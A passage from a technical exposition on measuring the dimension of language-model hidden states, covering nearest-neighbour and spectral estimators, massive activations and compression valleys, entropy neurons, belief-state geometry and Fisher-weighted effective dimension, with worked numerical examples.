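For example, if k is 4 and the distances are 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, the three logarithms are 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051. Their average is 0.127, so the estimate is 1/0.127, or 7.9. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* prints the formula without the final inverse, presumably by mistake, since that version would give a dimension of 0.127.

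Levina and Bickel average the local estimates over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20. For k = 2 the formula reduces to 1/log μ, but the result still depends on how the estimates are averaged. The four ratios above give local estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 5.5 and 13.0, whose ordinary mean is 12.4. Averaging the logarithms before inverting, as in the TwoNN calculation, gives their harmonic mean, 9.9. The formula also overestimates the dimension, on average by a factor of (k−1)/(k−2), which is 2 at k = 3 but only 1.06 at k = 20. According to Levina and Bickel, dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 would remove this bias in large samples.

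GRIDE, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) presented in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generalizes TwoNN to any two neighbours. It uses the ratio μ of the distances to neighbours n₂ and n₁, whose probability density is

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ μ^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂−n₁, n₁) ]

The beta function B is a constant that makes the total probability one. The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting n₁ to 1 and n₂ to 2 gives TwoNN. By convention n₂ is twice n₁, so estimating the dimension from neighbours 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 8 shows how it changes with scale. Viswanathan and colleagues tried values of n₂ from 2 to 256 on one prompt and chose 4. They got qualitatively similar results with two other local estimators. TLE uses the pairwise distances within a neighbourhood, and ESS uses the shapes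 of the simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) that the neighbours form.

### When the two families disagree

The participation ratio reflects how many directions the whole set of points extends into, while the intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the set. Points scattered at random around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because their variance is equal along two perpendicular directions. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, because each point's neighbours lie along the arc on either side of it. A curve that winds through a hundred directions could have a participation ratio near 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1.

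The participation ratio can also be lower than the estimated dimension. Levina and Bickel simulated a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which every pair of coordinates had the same correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9, one direction has variance 4.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, so the participation ratio is 1.2. But the cloud is still five-dimensional, and their estimate did not drop until ρ was very close to 1.

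Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, applied both kinds of measure to 10,000 Wikipedia embeddings from BGE-large, a model that turns each text into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The estimators work the same way on these embeddings as on hidden states from a middle layer. The participation ratio was about 158, and the Levina–Bickel estimate was 10.6. They had earlier reported about 16 for the same model after projecting the embeddings onto their leading principal components, which discarded many directions with little variance.

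The figure of 158 means that the variance is as concentrated as it would be if the embeddings spread evenly over 158 of the 1,024 directions. The 10.6 means that the number of neighbours around a typical embedding grows with distance about as fast as it would in ten or eleven dimensions. This combination would arise from a low-dimensional surface that bends through a much larger space, or from many small clusters that are each flat but oriented differently.

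Barman and colleagues wanted to know how many wrong texts lie close to the right one in a search. That number depends on local neighbourhoods, so they rely on the lower figure. The eigenvalues would be more useful for choosing how many principal components to keep.

The gap is more reliable than the exact values. Barman and colleagues also report a participation ratio of 124 for BGE-large in another test, perhaps on different texts. In their methods section, they refer to a "Levina–Bickel two-nearest-neighbour estimator", so it is unclear whether k was 2. If it was, an ordinary mean of the local estimates would be unreliable, because the bias factor (k−1)/(k−2) is infinite at k = 2.

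No fixed factor converts one kind of estimate into the other. Barman and colleagues give an effective dimension of 17.9 for hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which have 3,584 numbers each. This figure is apparently also a participation ratio. Their Levina–Bickel estimates are about 10 to 15 for all their models, so the two kinds of measure nearly agree on Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because a few dominant directions keep its participation ratio low.

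In a flat Gaussian cloud, the two families are directly related mathematically. Hadfield starts from the fact that the squared distance between two random points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, one for each direction. Matching the mean and variance of this sum to those of a scaled chi-squared distribution gives (Σλ)²/Σλ² degrees of freedom, which is the participation ratio. Typical distances therefore behave roughly as if the cloud had that many directions of equal variance. Nearest neighbours, however, are much closer than typical pairs. With enough points, their distances depend on every direction that has any variance, which is why Levina and Bickel's elongated cloud kept its dimension of five.

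### What distorts the estimates

A line with a little noise is one-dimensional at large scales and higher-dimensional at small ones. When ρ was very close to 1 in Levina and Bickel's simulation, 100 points looked like a line, but 2,000 points filled the space around it and gave a higher estimate. Collecting more hidden states can therefore raise the estimated dimension simply because the nearest neighbours are closer. Two studies that use the same k but different numbers of states measure dimension at different scales.

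The estimated dimension can depend heavily on the scale of distances used. Levina and Bickel also analysed 481 video frames of a rotating hand, each with 480 × 512 pixels. The correlation dimension was 3.9 over one range of distances and 19.7 over another, while their estimator gave 3.1. TwoNN uses the smallest available scale, where noise has the most influence. Denti and colleagues report that GRIDE is more robust because it can use more distant neighbours.

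But in larger neighbourhoods, curvature can distort the estimate. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, which is one-dimensional. A third of them lie within a straight-line distance of 1 from a given point, and all of them lie within a distance of 2. Doubling the distance therefore triples the number of points, which gives an estimate of 1.58 dimensions. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 1.00.

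Uneven density also causes errors. If a point belongs to a tight cluster of five in an otherwise empty region, its fifth neighbour is much farther away than its fourth, and the large ratio between the two distances lowers the estimate. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) uses TwoNN because density and curvature usually change little within the small region spanned by two neighbours. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the density assumption was approximately valid on their token sets up to about 20 neighbours.

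In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. If 1,000 points fill a ball evenly, the 20 closest to the centre lie within 14% of the ball's radius in two dimensions but within 82% in twenty. A neighbourhood meant to be local therefore spans most of the set's width and runs into its edges. Levina and Bickel found that all the estimators they compared gave values that were too low in high dimensions, and Hadfield found the same for TwoNN on synthetic data. The estimate of around 40 for last-token sets is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Since the error grows with dimension, a peak in a layer-by-layer curve probably looks flatter than it should.

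Spectral measures also depend on the number of states. For Gaussian noise with equal variance in each of D dimensions, N samples give an expected participation ratio of about ND/(N + D). With 1,024 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the ratio would be about 819 instead of 4,096. The measured dimensions of a 200-token prompt and a 1,000-token prompt can therefore differ only because of the prompts' lengths.

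All neighbour estimators return a number whether or not the states lie on a smooth surface. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates that hidden states in six small models occupy 1% to 3% of the available dimensions, or about 8 to 23 for vectors of 768 numbers. He excludes the starting vectors because statistical tests by other researchers found no such surface among them. Repeated tokens cause a further problem with these vectors. If a model does not add position information to them, every "the" in a prompt has the same starting vector, so its nearest neighbour is at distance zero and the TwoNN ratio is undefined.

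The estimate also depends on where in a layer one collects the vectors. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* takes them both from the output of each feedforward network (also called an MLP), before the model adds it to the residual stream, and from the stream afterwards. The feedforward outputs showed clearer peaks and sharper falls, while the residual stream changed more gradually. One would expect this, because the stream also contains everything that earlier layers added. The dimension of the feedforward outputs describes how varied one layer's contributions are, and a layer could write in only a few directions without reducing the dimension of the stream.

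### Massive activations and the compression valley

The most serious known distortion of dimension estimates in language models comes from the first token, which in many models is a special marker placed at the start of every text. Researchers call this token an attention sink because attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, often direct most of their attention to it even though it carries no information about the text. In the middle layers, its hidden state often contains massive activations, which are individual values thousands of times larger than normal.

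The matrix entropy of the hidden states of a prompt's tokens also falls steeply in the middle layers and recovers later. Skean and colleagues had documented this pattern, which researchers call a compression valley. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (October 2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues traced both attention sinks and the valley to massive activations.

The argument for the valley is purely mathematical. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the total squared length of all the other states in the prompt. The top eigenvalue of ZZᵀ is the largest amount of squared length that lies along any single direction, so it is at least the amount along the direction of the first token's state. That state contributes all of M. The others contribute αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and expresses how closely they align with it. The top share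 is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

The entropy would be highest if the remaining 1 − p were divided equally among all the other available directions. With r directions in total, this gives an upper limit:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 1,024 tokens, and all states except the first have the same length and are perpendicular to one another and to the first. No arrangement of the other states could give a higher entropy. The result then depends only on how long the first state is:

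| Length of the first state relative to the others | Maximum matrix entropy | Equivalent number of equal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.61 | 745 |
| 100 times | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 0.015 | 1.02 |

When one state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the measure gives about one dimension, although the other 1,023 states occupy 1,023 dimensions. Centring would not help, because subtracting the average removes a vector that all states share but leaves a single outlier with 1,023/1,024 of its squared length.

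An outlier affects neighbour measures much less, though the effect again depends on the method of averaging. Suppose the outlier's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1,000 and 1,001. The log of the ratio of these distances is almost zero, so the outlier changes the TwoNN estimate by about 0.1%. However, the outlier's local dimension is about 1,000, which would add roughly 1 to an ordinary mean over 1,024 points.

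### The evidence from the models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models from the Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma and Bloom families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. The length of the first token's state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. Entropy fell and attention sinks appeared at the same depth. Across the models, layer-to-layer changes in this length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. The correlation with attention sinks was 0.58.

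In each model, this happens at the same layer regardless of the text. In Pythia 410M it is always layer 5. Results on code, web text and competition mathematics were very similar. Three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but each was tested on only one prompt, which is weak evidence on its own. In Pythia, the three effects appeared together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

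The upper limit on entropy was close to the measured value in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, so the massive activation, once present, accounts for nearly all of the low entropy. Towards the end of the network, the other states grow until the first is less than ten times as long. Entropy can then recover because, as the table above shows, a tenfold difference hardly limits it. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because all the states start out long and the model then shrinks every state except the first.

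To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feedforward network's contribution to the first token in the layers that create the massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, this was the first layer. The first token's state then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the share of heads that treated it as a sink fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build the massive activation in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the valley, and removing all of them eliminated it.

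Attention sinks responded less consistently. In some models they persisted after the entropy had recovered. The evidence that massive activations cause the valley is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause the sinks.

### What remains without the outlier

The intervention removes nearly all of the fall in entropy in Llama 3 8B, but the remaining level is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about units. The text gives the entropies in bits, but the figure labels describe them as normalized, which usually means divided by the maximum. If the unit is bits, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 1.4 equal directions, which would still be extreme compression. If it is a fraction of the maximum, the same value corresponds to 14 equal directions for a prompt of 200 tokens. The second interpretation fits the figure labels and the paper's description of the result as decompression.

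The intervention also changes the model, because without attention sinks, heads distribute their attention differently and every later hidden state may change. The result shows that the valley depends on the massive activation, but not how many dimensions the other tokens occupy in the unmodified model. A simpler test would drop the first token's state from the set and recompute the entropy, without changing the model. A second test, scaling all states to the same length before computing the entropy, would be useful because many models normalize each state before attention and before the feedforward network. Those parts of the layer never receive the huge difference in length that dominates the measure.

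Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a broader theory on their findings, in which models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of their depth, compress it until about 85%, and then refine it into a prediction. Attention sinks would limit mixing in the middle phase, because a head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The attention patterns they report support this part of the theory, which does not depend on matrix entropy.

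The claim that the middle layers compress information is weaker. The paper supports it by comparing two ways of extracting answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with the logit lens stays roughly flat until about half the depth and then climbs to the end, whereas accuracy with a linear classifier trained separately at each layer peaks between 25% and 75% of the depth. The paper suggests that compression makes the relevant features easier for the classifier to separate.

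However, the low entropy is measured over the states of all tokens within one prompt, while a classifier compares states across prompts. A huge first-token state in each prompt doesn't bring the states of different prompts closer together. The classifier's peak may well have another cause, such as later layers replacing general information about the text with information about the next token.

The same distinction limits how much massive activations can explain elsewhere. A set of last-token states contains no first-token states unless a text has only one token, so the length of the first token's state cannot directly cause a drop in that set's dimension at any layer.

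A very long first state has more effect on the average of a prompt's hidden states. If the first state is 1,000 times as long as the others in a prompt of 200 tokens, it contributes a vector about five times the length of an ordinary state to the average. This vector is practically identical for every text, so it would dominate an uncentred matrix entropy across prompts. Centring would remove it if the prompts all had the same number of tokens.

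## Why neither measure determines the other

A dimension measure depends on how the hidden states lie relative to one another, while a prediction readout depends on how each state lies relative to the rows of the unembedding matrix. Either relation can change without the other. For example, a massive activation at the first token can push the matrix entropy of a prompt's hidden states close to zero without changing the prediction decoded from any other token at that layer.

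Small examples are enough to prove that neither measure determines the other. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below have a vocabulary of three tokens, hidden states of three numbers, an identity unembedding matrix and no final normalization, so the logits are the numbers in the hidden state.

### Rotating and stretching the states

The state (3, 0, 0) gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, with an entropy of 0.37 nats. Rotating the whole set of states about the origin can move this one to (1.73, 1.73, 1.73). Its three logits are then equal, so its entropy rises to 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens. The participation ratio, the matrix entropy and every neighbour estimate stay the same, because the rotation preserves every distance between states and every eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

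Adding a final RMSNorm does not remove the effect. Both states have a root mean square of 1.73, so the logits become (1.73, 0, 0) before the rotation and (1, 1, 1) after it, with entropies of 0.76 and 1.10. If we rotated the rows of the unembedding matrix together with the states, the predictions would not change. A dimension measure gives the same value whether or not we rotate the unembedding matrix, because it does not involve that matrix.

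The geometry can also change while the predictions stay fixed. Suppose the states at a middle layer have variance 1 in each of ten directions. If we multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide it by 10 again just before the next layer, the model gives the same output for every input, but the participation ratio of the stretched states falls from 10 to 1.2. Their true intrinsic dimension is still ten, because an invertible linear map cannot create or remove directions. An estimate from a finite number of states may change, though, because stretching changes which states are neighbours.

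Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran ten models on the same texts, measured the distance between every pair of texts in each model, and checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between next-token distributions and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer states. Randomly stretching the hidden states without changing the outputs steadily reduced the agreement between hidden states but had no effect on the agreement between predictions.

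A model's output does not require any particular distances between its hidden states, so the agreement of 0.62 must come from training and architecture. Regularities in the dimension of hidden states may well have the same origin, and one can only establish them by measuring.

### Scaling the logits

Doubling all the logits in the first example gives (6, 0, 0), which raises the first token's probability to 0.995 and lowers the entropy from 0.37 to 0.03. If we obtain the larger logits by doubling every hidden state, all distances double and all eigenvalues quadruple. Dimension estimates use only ratios of distances or shares of variance, so they do not change. If we double the unembedding matrix instead, the hidden states stay the same, and so do the dimension estimates.

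Doubling a hidden state leaves the logits unchanged because the final RMSNorm cancels the change in scale. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), only the state's direction determines which tokens score highest. The normalization's learned weights and the unembedding matrix are applied after this rescaling, so doubling either one still doubles the logits.

Conversely, lengthening a single state can change the matrix entropy of the whole prompt while leaving that state's decoded distribution practically unchanged, also because of normalization. A long enough state dominates the matrix entropy, as massive activations do.

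### Directions that hardly affect the logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The states (3, 0, 0), (4, 1, 1) and (10, 7, 7) therefore decode to the same distribution. States spread along this line occupy one dimension, but their predictions do not vary.

Trained unembedding matrices have more directions of this kind. A singular value decomposition finds them by splitting the space of hidden states into perpendicular directions and calculating how much the matrix stretches a vector along each one. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this to GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions and 50,257 tokens. They found that the stretching factors drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction, and they call the remaining dozen or so directions an effective null space. They were surprised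 that training produced this, because the matrix maps into a much larger space and could preserve every direction.

The other directions also differ greatly in their effect. Miyashita decomposed the unembedding matrices of three models and reports these stretching factors:

| Model | Largest | Second | Twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7 | 107.2 | about 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
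| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8 | 11.4 | 5.1 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving the normalized state one unit along the first direction changes the logit vector 5.9 times as much as moving it one unit along the second. This ratio probably overstates the difference in their effects on predictions, because Miyashita did not subtract the average row from the matrix. Part of the first direction's effect may therefore be to raise all logits together, which softmax cancels. A covariance-based dimension measure, however, counts equal variance equally along all of these directions, including those in the null space.

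### Entropy neurons

With a final normalization, a direction that has no direct effect on the logits can still change how confident the prediction is. For example, we can add a fourth number to the hidden state and give it zero weight in the unembedding matrix. The state (3, 0, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 1.5, so its logits are (2, 0, 0) and its entropy is 0.67. The state (3, 0, 0, 4) has a root mean square of 2.5, so its logits are (1.2, 0, 0) and its entropy is 0.92. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability drops from 0.79 to 0.62.

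Language models can change their hidden states in ways that barely affect the logits directly. Each neuron in a feedforward network adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have unusually long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons are probably useful in some other way. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons and suspected that they regulate the model's confidence, but didn't know how. Stolfo and colleagues found that their output vectors lie almost entirely in the null space of the unembedding matrix, which maps hidden states to logits.

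To test the mechanism, they set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the denominator of the final LayerNorm held at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and most of it for some of them. The entropy neurons therefore act largely by lengthening the state, so that the normalization shrinks everything else in it.

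Entropy neurons can limit a model's confidence in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the activation of one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small at its average over the first copy, the prediction entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain. They found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, though the effects varied.

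Later studies add some qualifications:

- *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed the main effect in GPT-2 Medium, where removing three such neurons changed entropy far more than loss. Versions of the model without LayerNorm are overconfident, but the loss of these neurons explains only part of this.
- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons do not explain why the two differ in confidence.
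- *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling entropy neurons changed whether models answered from the prompt or from what they had learned in training more often than disabling random neurons did. Their influence is therefore not always limited to confidence.

Because of this mechanism, variation in the null space barely changes the ranking of tokens but can change the entropy. Predictions stay fixed only if the length of the state does too. Suppose the states are (3, 0, 0, a, b) with a² + b² = 16, and the unembedding matrix gives no weight to the last two coordinates. The states all have length 5, so they decode to the same distribution. Yet they form a circle, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and, if they are evenly spread, a participation ratio of 2. In a 12-dimensional null space, the states could form an 11-dimensional sphere and still all decode to the same distribution.

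### Equal next-token predictions, different futures

Some variation has no effect on the next token but matters for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states (its own, not the network's) with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each of the process's states, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

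The simplest of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. The following values come from the rules of the process:

| Tokens seen | What comes next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any point in the cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | The random bit | 0.5 | 0 |
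| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.75 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, so a prediction readout that matched the optimal next-token distribution could not distinguish them. A model that discarded the differences between them would be worse at predicting the token after that.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such distinctions, using a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and leads to 36 belief states, each of which assigns a probability to every hidden state. Because these five probabilities add up to one, belief states can vary in four dimensions, while the next-token distribution covers only two tokens and can vary in just one.

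A linear map fitted to predict the correct belief state from the network's residual stream produced a set of decoded beliefs. The distances between these decoded beliefs closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relation). They matched the distances between the correct next-token predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that its next-token predictions do not contain.

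This result required combining the hidden states from all layers. The fit was poor at each layer alone, including the last, so measuring dimension at any single layer would have missed part of the structure. A linear map with more inputs also has more freedom to fit, so the combined result is less convincing than a good fit at one layer would have been.

The fit is poor at the last layer because a token's last-layer state needs to contain only the next-token prediction. Later positions can attend to the token's earlier-layer states, but only the unembedding step uses the last one.

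Mess3, a control process, has three hidden states and three tokens, and each belief corresponds to a different next-token distribution. As expected, the beliefs remained decodable at the last layer, in a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional state. However, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 study of networks trained on Mess3, found a fractal pattern after the attention step that did not match the geometry of the belief states. The belief geometry appeared only in the final output.

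### Belief states in large language models

Shai and colleagues trained their networks on the same processes they later tested them on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used six pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each one 20,000-letter sequences (beginning, for example, "F Q V F Q") generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to work out the process from the prompt alone. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

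Linear maps recovered the correct belief states past position 15,000 with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When Balcells and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among positions, the fit became extremely poor. They also checked how much better beliefs could be decoded than next-token predictions alone would allow. They found no surplus for Mess3, where beliefs and next-token predictions are equivalent, and a surplus roughly as large as the theory predicts for the other processes.

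They then intervened on the part of the hidden state that encodes the belief. Inserting an appropriate belief left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse, so the models use this part of the state. For most combinations of model and process, a tuned lens trained on the true next-token probabilities predicted better than the model's own output. Hidden states can therefore contain even next-token information that only partly affects the final prediction.

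*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state process in text more realistic than sequences of three letters, and a model trained on it also developed linearly decodable beliefs. But R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the same eight states without their order. Enough text from one state makes it fairly obvious which state is active, so knowing the order of the states adds little. A high R² in realistic text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the structure of the process.

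Nobody can compute the correct belief states for natural language. Shai and colleagues expect these states to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could represent them only in compressed form. It is therefore unknown how much of the dimension measured in ordinary hidden states comes from distinctions about later tokens.

### When dimension and entropy rise together

The examples so far show that neither measure logically implies the other. But several of them compare different models, while a single trained model uses the same unembedding matrix for all its inputs. A trained model also cannot freely rescale its logits, because training penalizes predictions that are too confident or not confident enough. Within one model, texts with higher-dimensional hidden states could still tend to have more uncertain predictions, and Viswanathan and colleagues found a moderate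 correlation of this kind.

They offer a partial explanation. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, so the logits should have about the same intrinsic dimension as the last hidden states. What remains is to connect the dimension of the logits to entropy, and for this they use a simple model in which the next-token distributions are spread uniformly over all possible distributions on D outcomes. One can generate such a distribution by cutting a stick of length 1 at D − 1 random points and using the lengths of the pieces as probabilities. The mean entropy is then

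1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D − 1

Viswanathan and colleagues take this from known results on the Dirichlet distribution, but it also has a short derivation. All D probabilities behave alike, so the mean entropy is D times the mean of −p log p for one of them. The density of a single piece's length p is (D − 1)(1 − p)^(D−2), which gives

mean entropy = ∫ D(D − 1) p (1 − p)^(D−2) · (−log p) dp, from 0 to 1

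The factor multiplying −log p is the density of the second smallest of D random numbers between 0 and 1. There are D choices for the number that equals p and D − 1 for the one below it, which is below p with probability p. The other D − 2 numbers are all above p with probability (1 − p)^(D−2).

So the mean entropy is the average of −log p for the second smallest number. For a random number between 0 and 1, −log p is distributed like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at a constant rate, with a mean of 1. Smaller numbers give longer lifetimes, so the second smallest number corresponds to the second longest lifetime among D bulbs, which ends at the second-to-last failure. On average, the first failure comes after 1/D, the next after a further 1/(D − 1), and so on, down to a further 1/2 for the second-to-last. The total is 1/D + … + 1/3 + 1/2, the formula above.

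| Outcomes D | Dimension | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy, log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.19 | 4.61 |

The dimension is D − 1 because the probabilities must add up to one, so the others determine the last. Viswanathan and colleagues use one symbol for both the dimension and the number of outcomes, but the difference of one hardly matters when D is large. The mean entropy then approaches log D − 0.42, so doubling the dimension adds about 0.69 nats to it.

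The link depends on the assumption of uniformity. With two outcomes, doubling the logits lowers the mean entropy from 0.50 to about 0.34, but the dimension is still 1 because the distributions still fill the whole range from certainty of one outcome to certainty of the other. Multiplying the logits by larger and larger factors brings the mean entropy arbitrarily close to zero without changing the dimension.

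Mean prediction entropy is an average over individual predictions, while dimension depends on how the predictions differ from one another. A thousand states that each predict a different token with near certainty have almost no prediction entropy, yet their distributions spread over 999 dimensions. If every state instead gives a nearly uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, the mean entropy is about 10.8 nats, but the distributions are almost the same point. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their relation might not hold for other shapes and has not been proved in general.

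### Weighting directions by their effect on the prediction

A different approach is to build the predictions into the measure of dimension. If one nudges a final hidden state by a small vector δ, after normalization, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

½ · δᵀFδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, p is the list of token probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Mabrok derives the formula from the fact that a nudge to the hidden state changes a token's log probability according to how the token's row differs from the p-weighted average row. F, called the Fisher matrix, is therefore the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, weighted by p. Its eigenvalues measure how sensitive the prediction is to movement in each of a set of perpendicular directions.

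In the three-token example, the Fisher matrix at the state (3, 0, 0) has eigenvalues of 0.124, 0.045 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (1, 1, 1), which raises all logits equally. A rotation that moves the state to (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) changes the eigenvalues to 0.333, 0.333 and 0, but applying the same rotation to all the hidden states does not change the eigenvalues of their covariance.

It also limits how many directions can matter. Suppose k tokens are equally likely and all others have zero probability. F is then the covariance of only k rows. The differences between these rows and their average sum to zero, so they span at most k − 1 directions. If two tokens are possible, only movement along the difference between their rows affects the prediction. If the model is completely certain of one token, no small nudge has any effect.

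Softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so the count of nonzero eigenvalues is of little use in practice. As *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) also notes, the general upper limit is the length of the state or the vocabulary size minus one, whichever is smaller. Picozzi therefore uses a soft count, the effective dimension

N(α) = Σ λ / (λ + α)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. An eigenvalue much larger than the threshold α adds almost 1, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. With α = 0.05, the confident state (3, 0, 0) has an effective dimension of 1.2 and the uniform one 1.7. With α = 0.001, both are close to 2, so a value means little unless one knows the threshold.

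This dimension is defined for a single state, unlike the measures in the previous section. It counts the directions in which the prediction could change, rather than those in which a set of states varies. The prediction could be sensitive to many directions in which the model's states rarely vary.

To extend this approach to earlier layers, one multiplies the nudge by the derivative of the final state with respect to the earlier one. This derivative is computed separately for each text, not averaged over texts as in the J-lens. Picozzi compared the predicted and actual changes for small nudges at three depths in 11 models. The median ratio was 1.000, and the range was 0.948 to 1.224.

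In another test, he removed individual features from the hidden states of Pythia-410M, using directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits each state into a few active components). The Fisher prediction ranked the resulting changes in output almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The size of each feature's activation was also a good guide to its effect on the output, though a less accurate one, with a correlation of 0.896.

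### How well token probabilities predict the effective dimension

If k equally likely tokens allow at most k − 1 sensitive directions, the probabilities alone may be enough to predict the effective dimension. Picozzi tested two methods of doing this on 14 models from seven families, with 192 texts for each. One method estimated the eigenvalues from the sorted token probabilities, multiplied by a constant. The other also weighted each probability by the squared distance of the token's unembedding row from the average row.

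In all seven families, the probabilities alone predicted the effective dimension more accurately than the weighted version did, but the weighted version better predicted how quickly the eigenvalues decline from largest to smallest. The number of sensitive directions therefore depends mainly on how concentrated the probabilities are, while the relative strengths of those directions also depend on the unembedding matrix.

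One technical choice favours this result. Stretching the coordinates of the hidden states changes the eigenvalues of F, so Picozzi first replaced the columns of the centred unembedding matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. This makes the effective dimension independent of the choice of coordinates. It also removes the unevenness in Miyashita's table, where some directions affect the logits many times more strongly than others. Removing that information leaves less besides the probabilities that could serve as a predictor.

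The prediction can also fail if likely tokens have similar unembedding rows. Ten equally likely tokens allow up to nine sensitive directions, but if their rows all lie close to a single line, only one direction has much effect. In Picozzi's artificial examples, the eigenvalues no longer followed the probabilities when the rows were strongly aligned.

The Fisher-weighted measure links dimension closely to prediction by construction. The dimension of a set of hidden states has no such link, because the states can vary along directions that don't affect the next-token prediction. Some of that variation may still be important. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, the beliefs after "0, 1" and "1, 0" both give even odds for the next token, as does every mixture of the two. A Fisher matrix for the next token therefore gives no weight to the difference between these beliefs, although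 that difference affects the prediction for the token after that. Including such differences would require adding the effect of each nudge on predictions at later positions.

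## How dimension changes across layers and what those layers contain

Researchers train probes to find out what a layer's hidden states encode, because the dimension of those states does not show this. They run a frozen model on many texts, collect the hidden states from one layer, and train a small classifier to predict a known property of each text from them, such as its length or whether two of its words have been swapped. If the classifier beats chance on new texts, the layer contains that property in a form the classifier can use. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy to compare with the curve of dimension.

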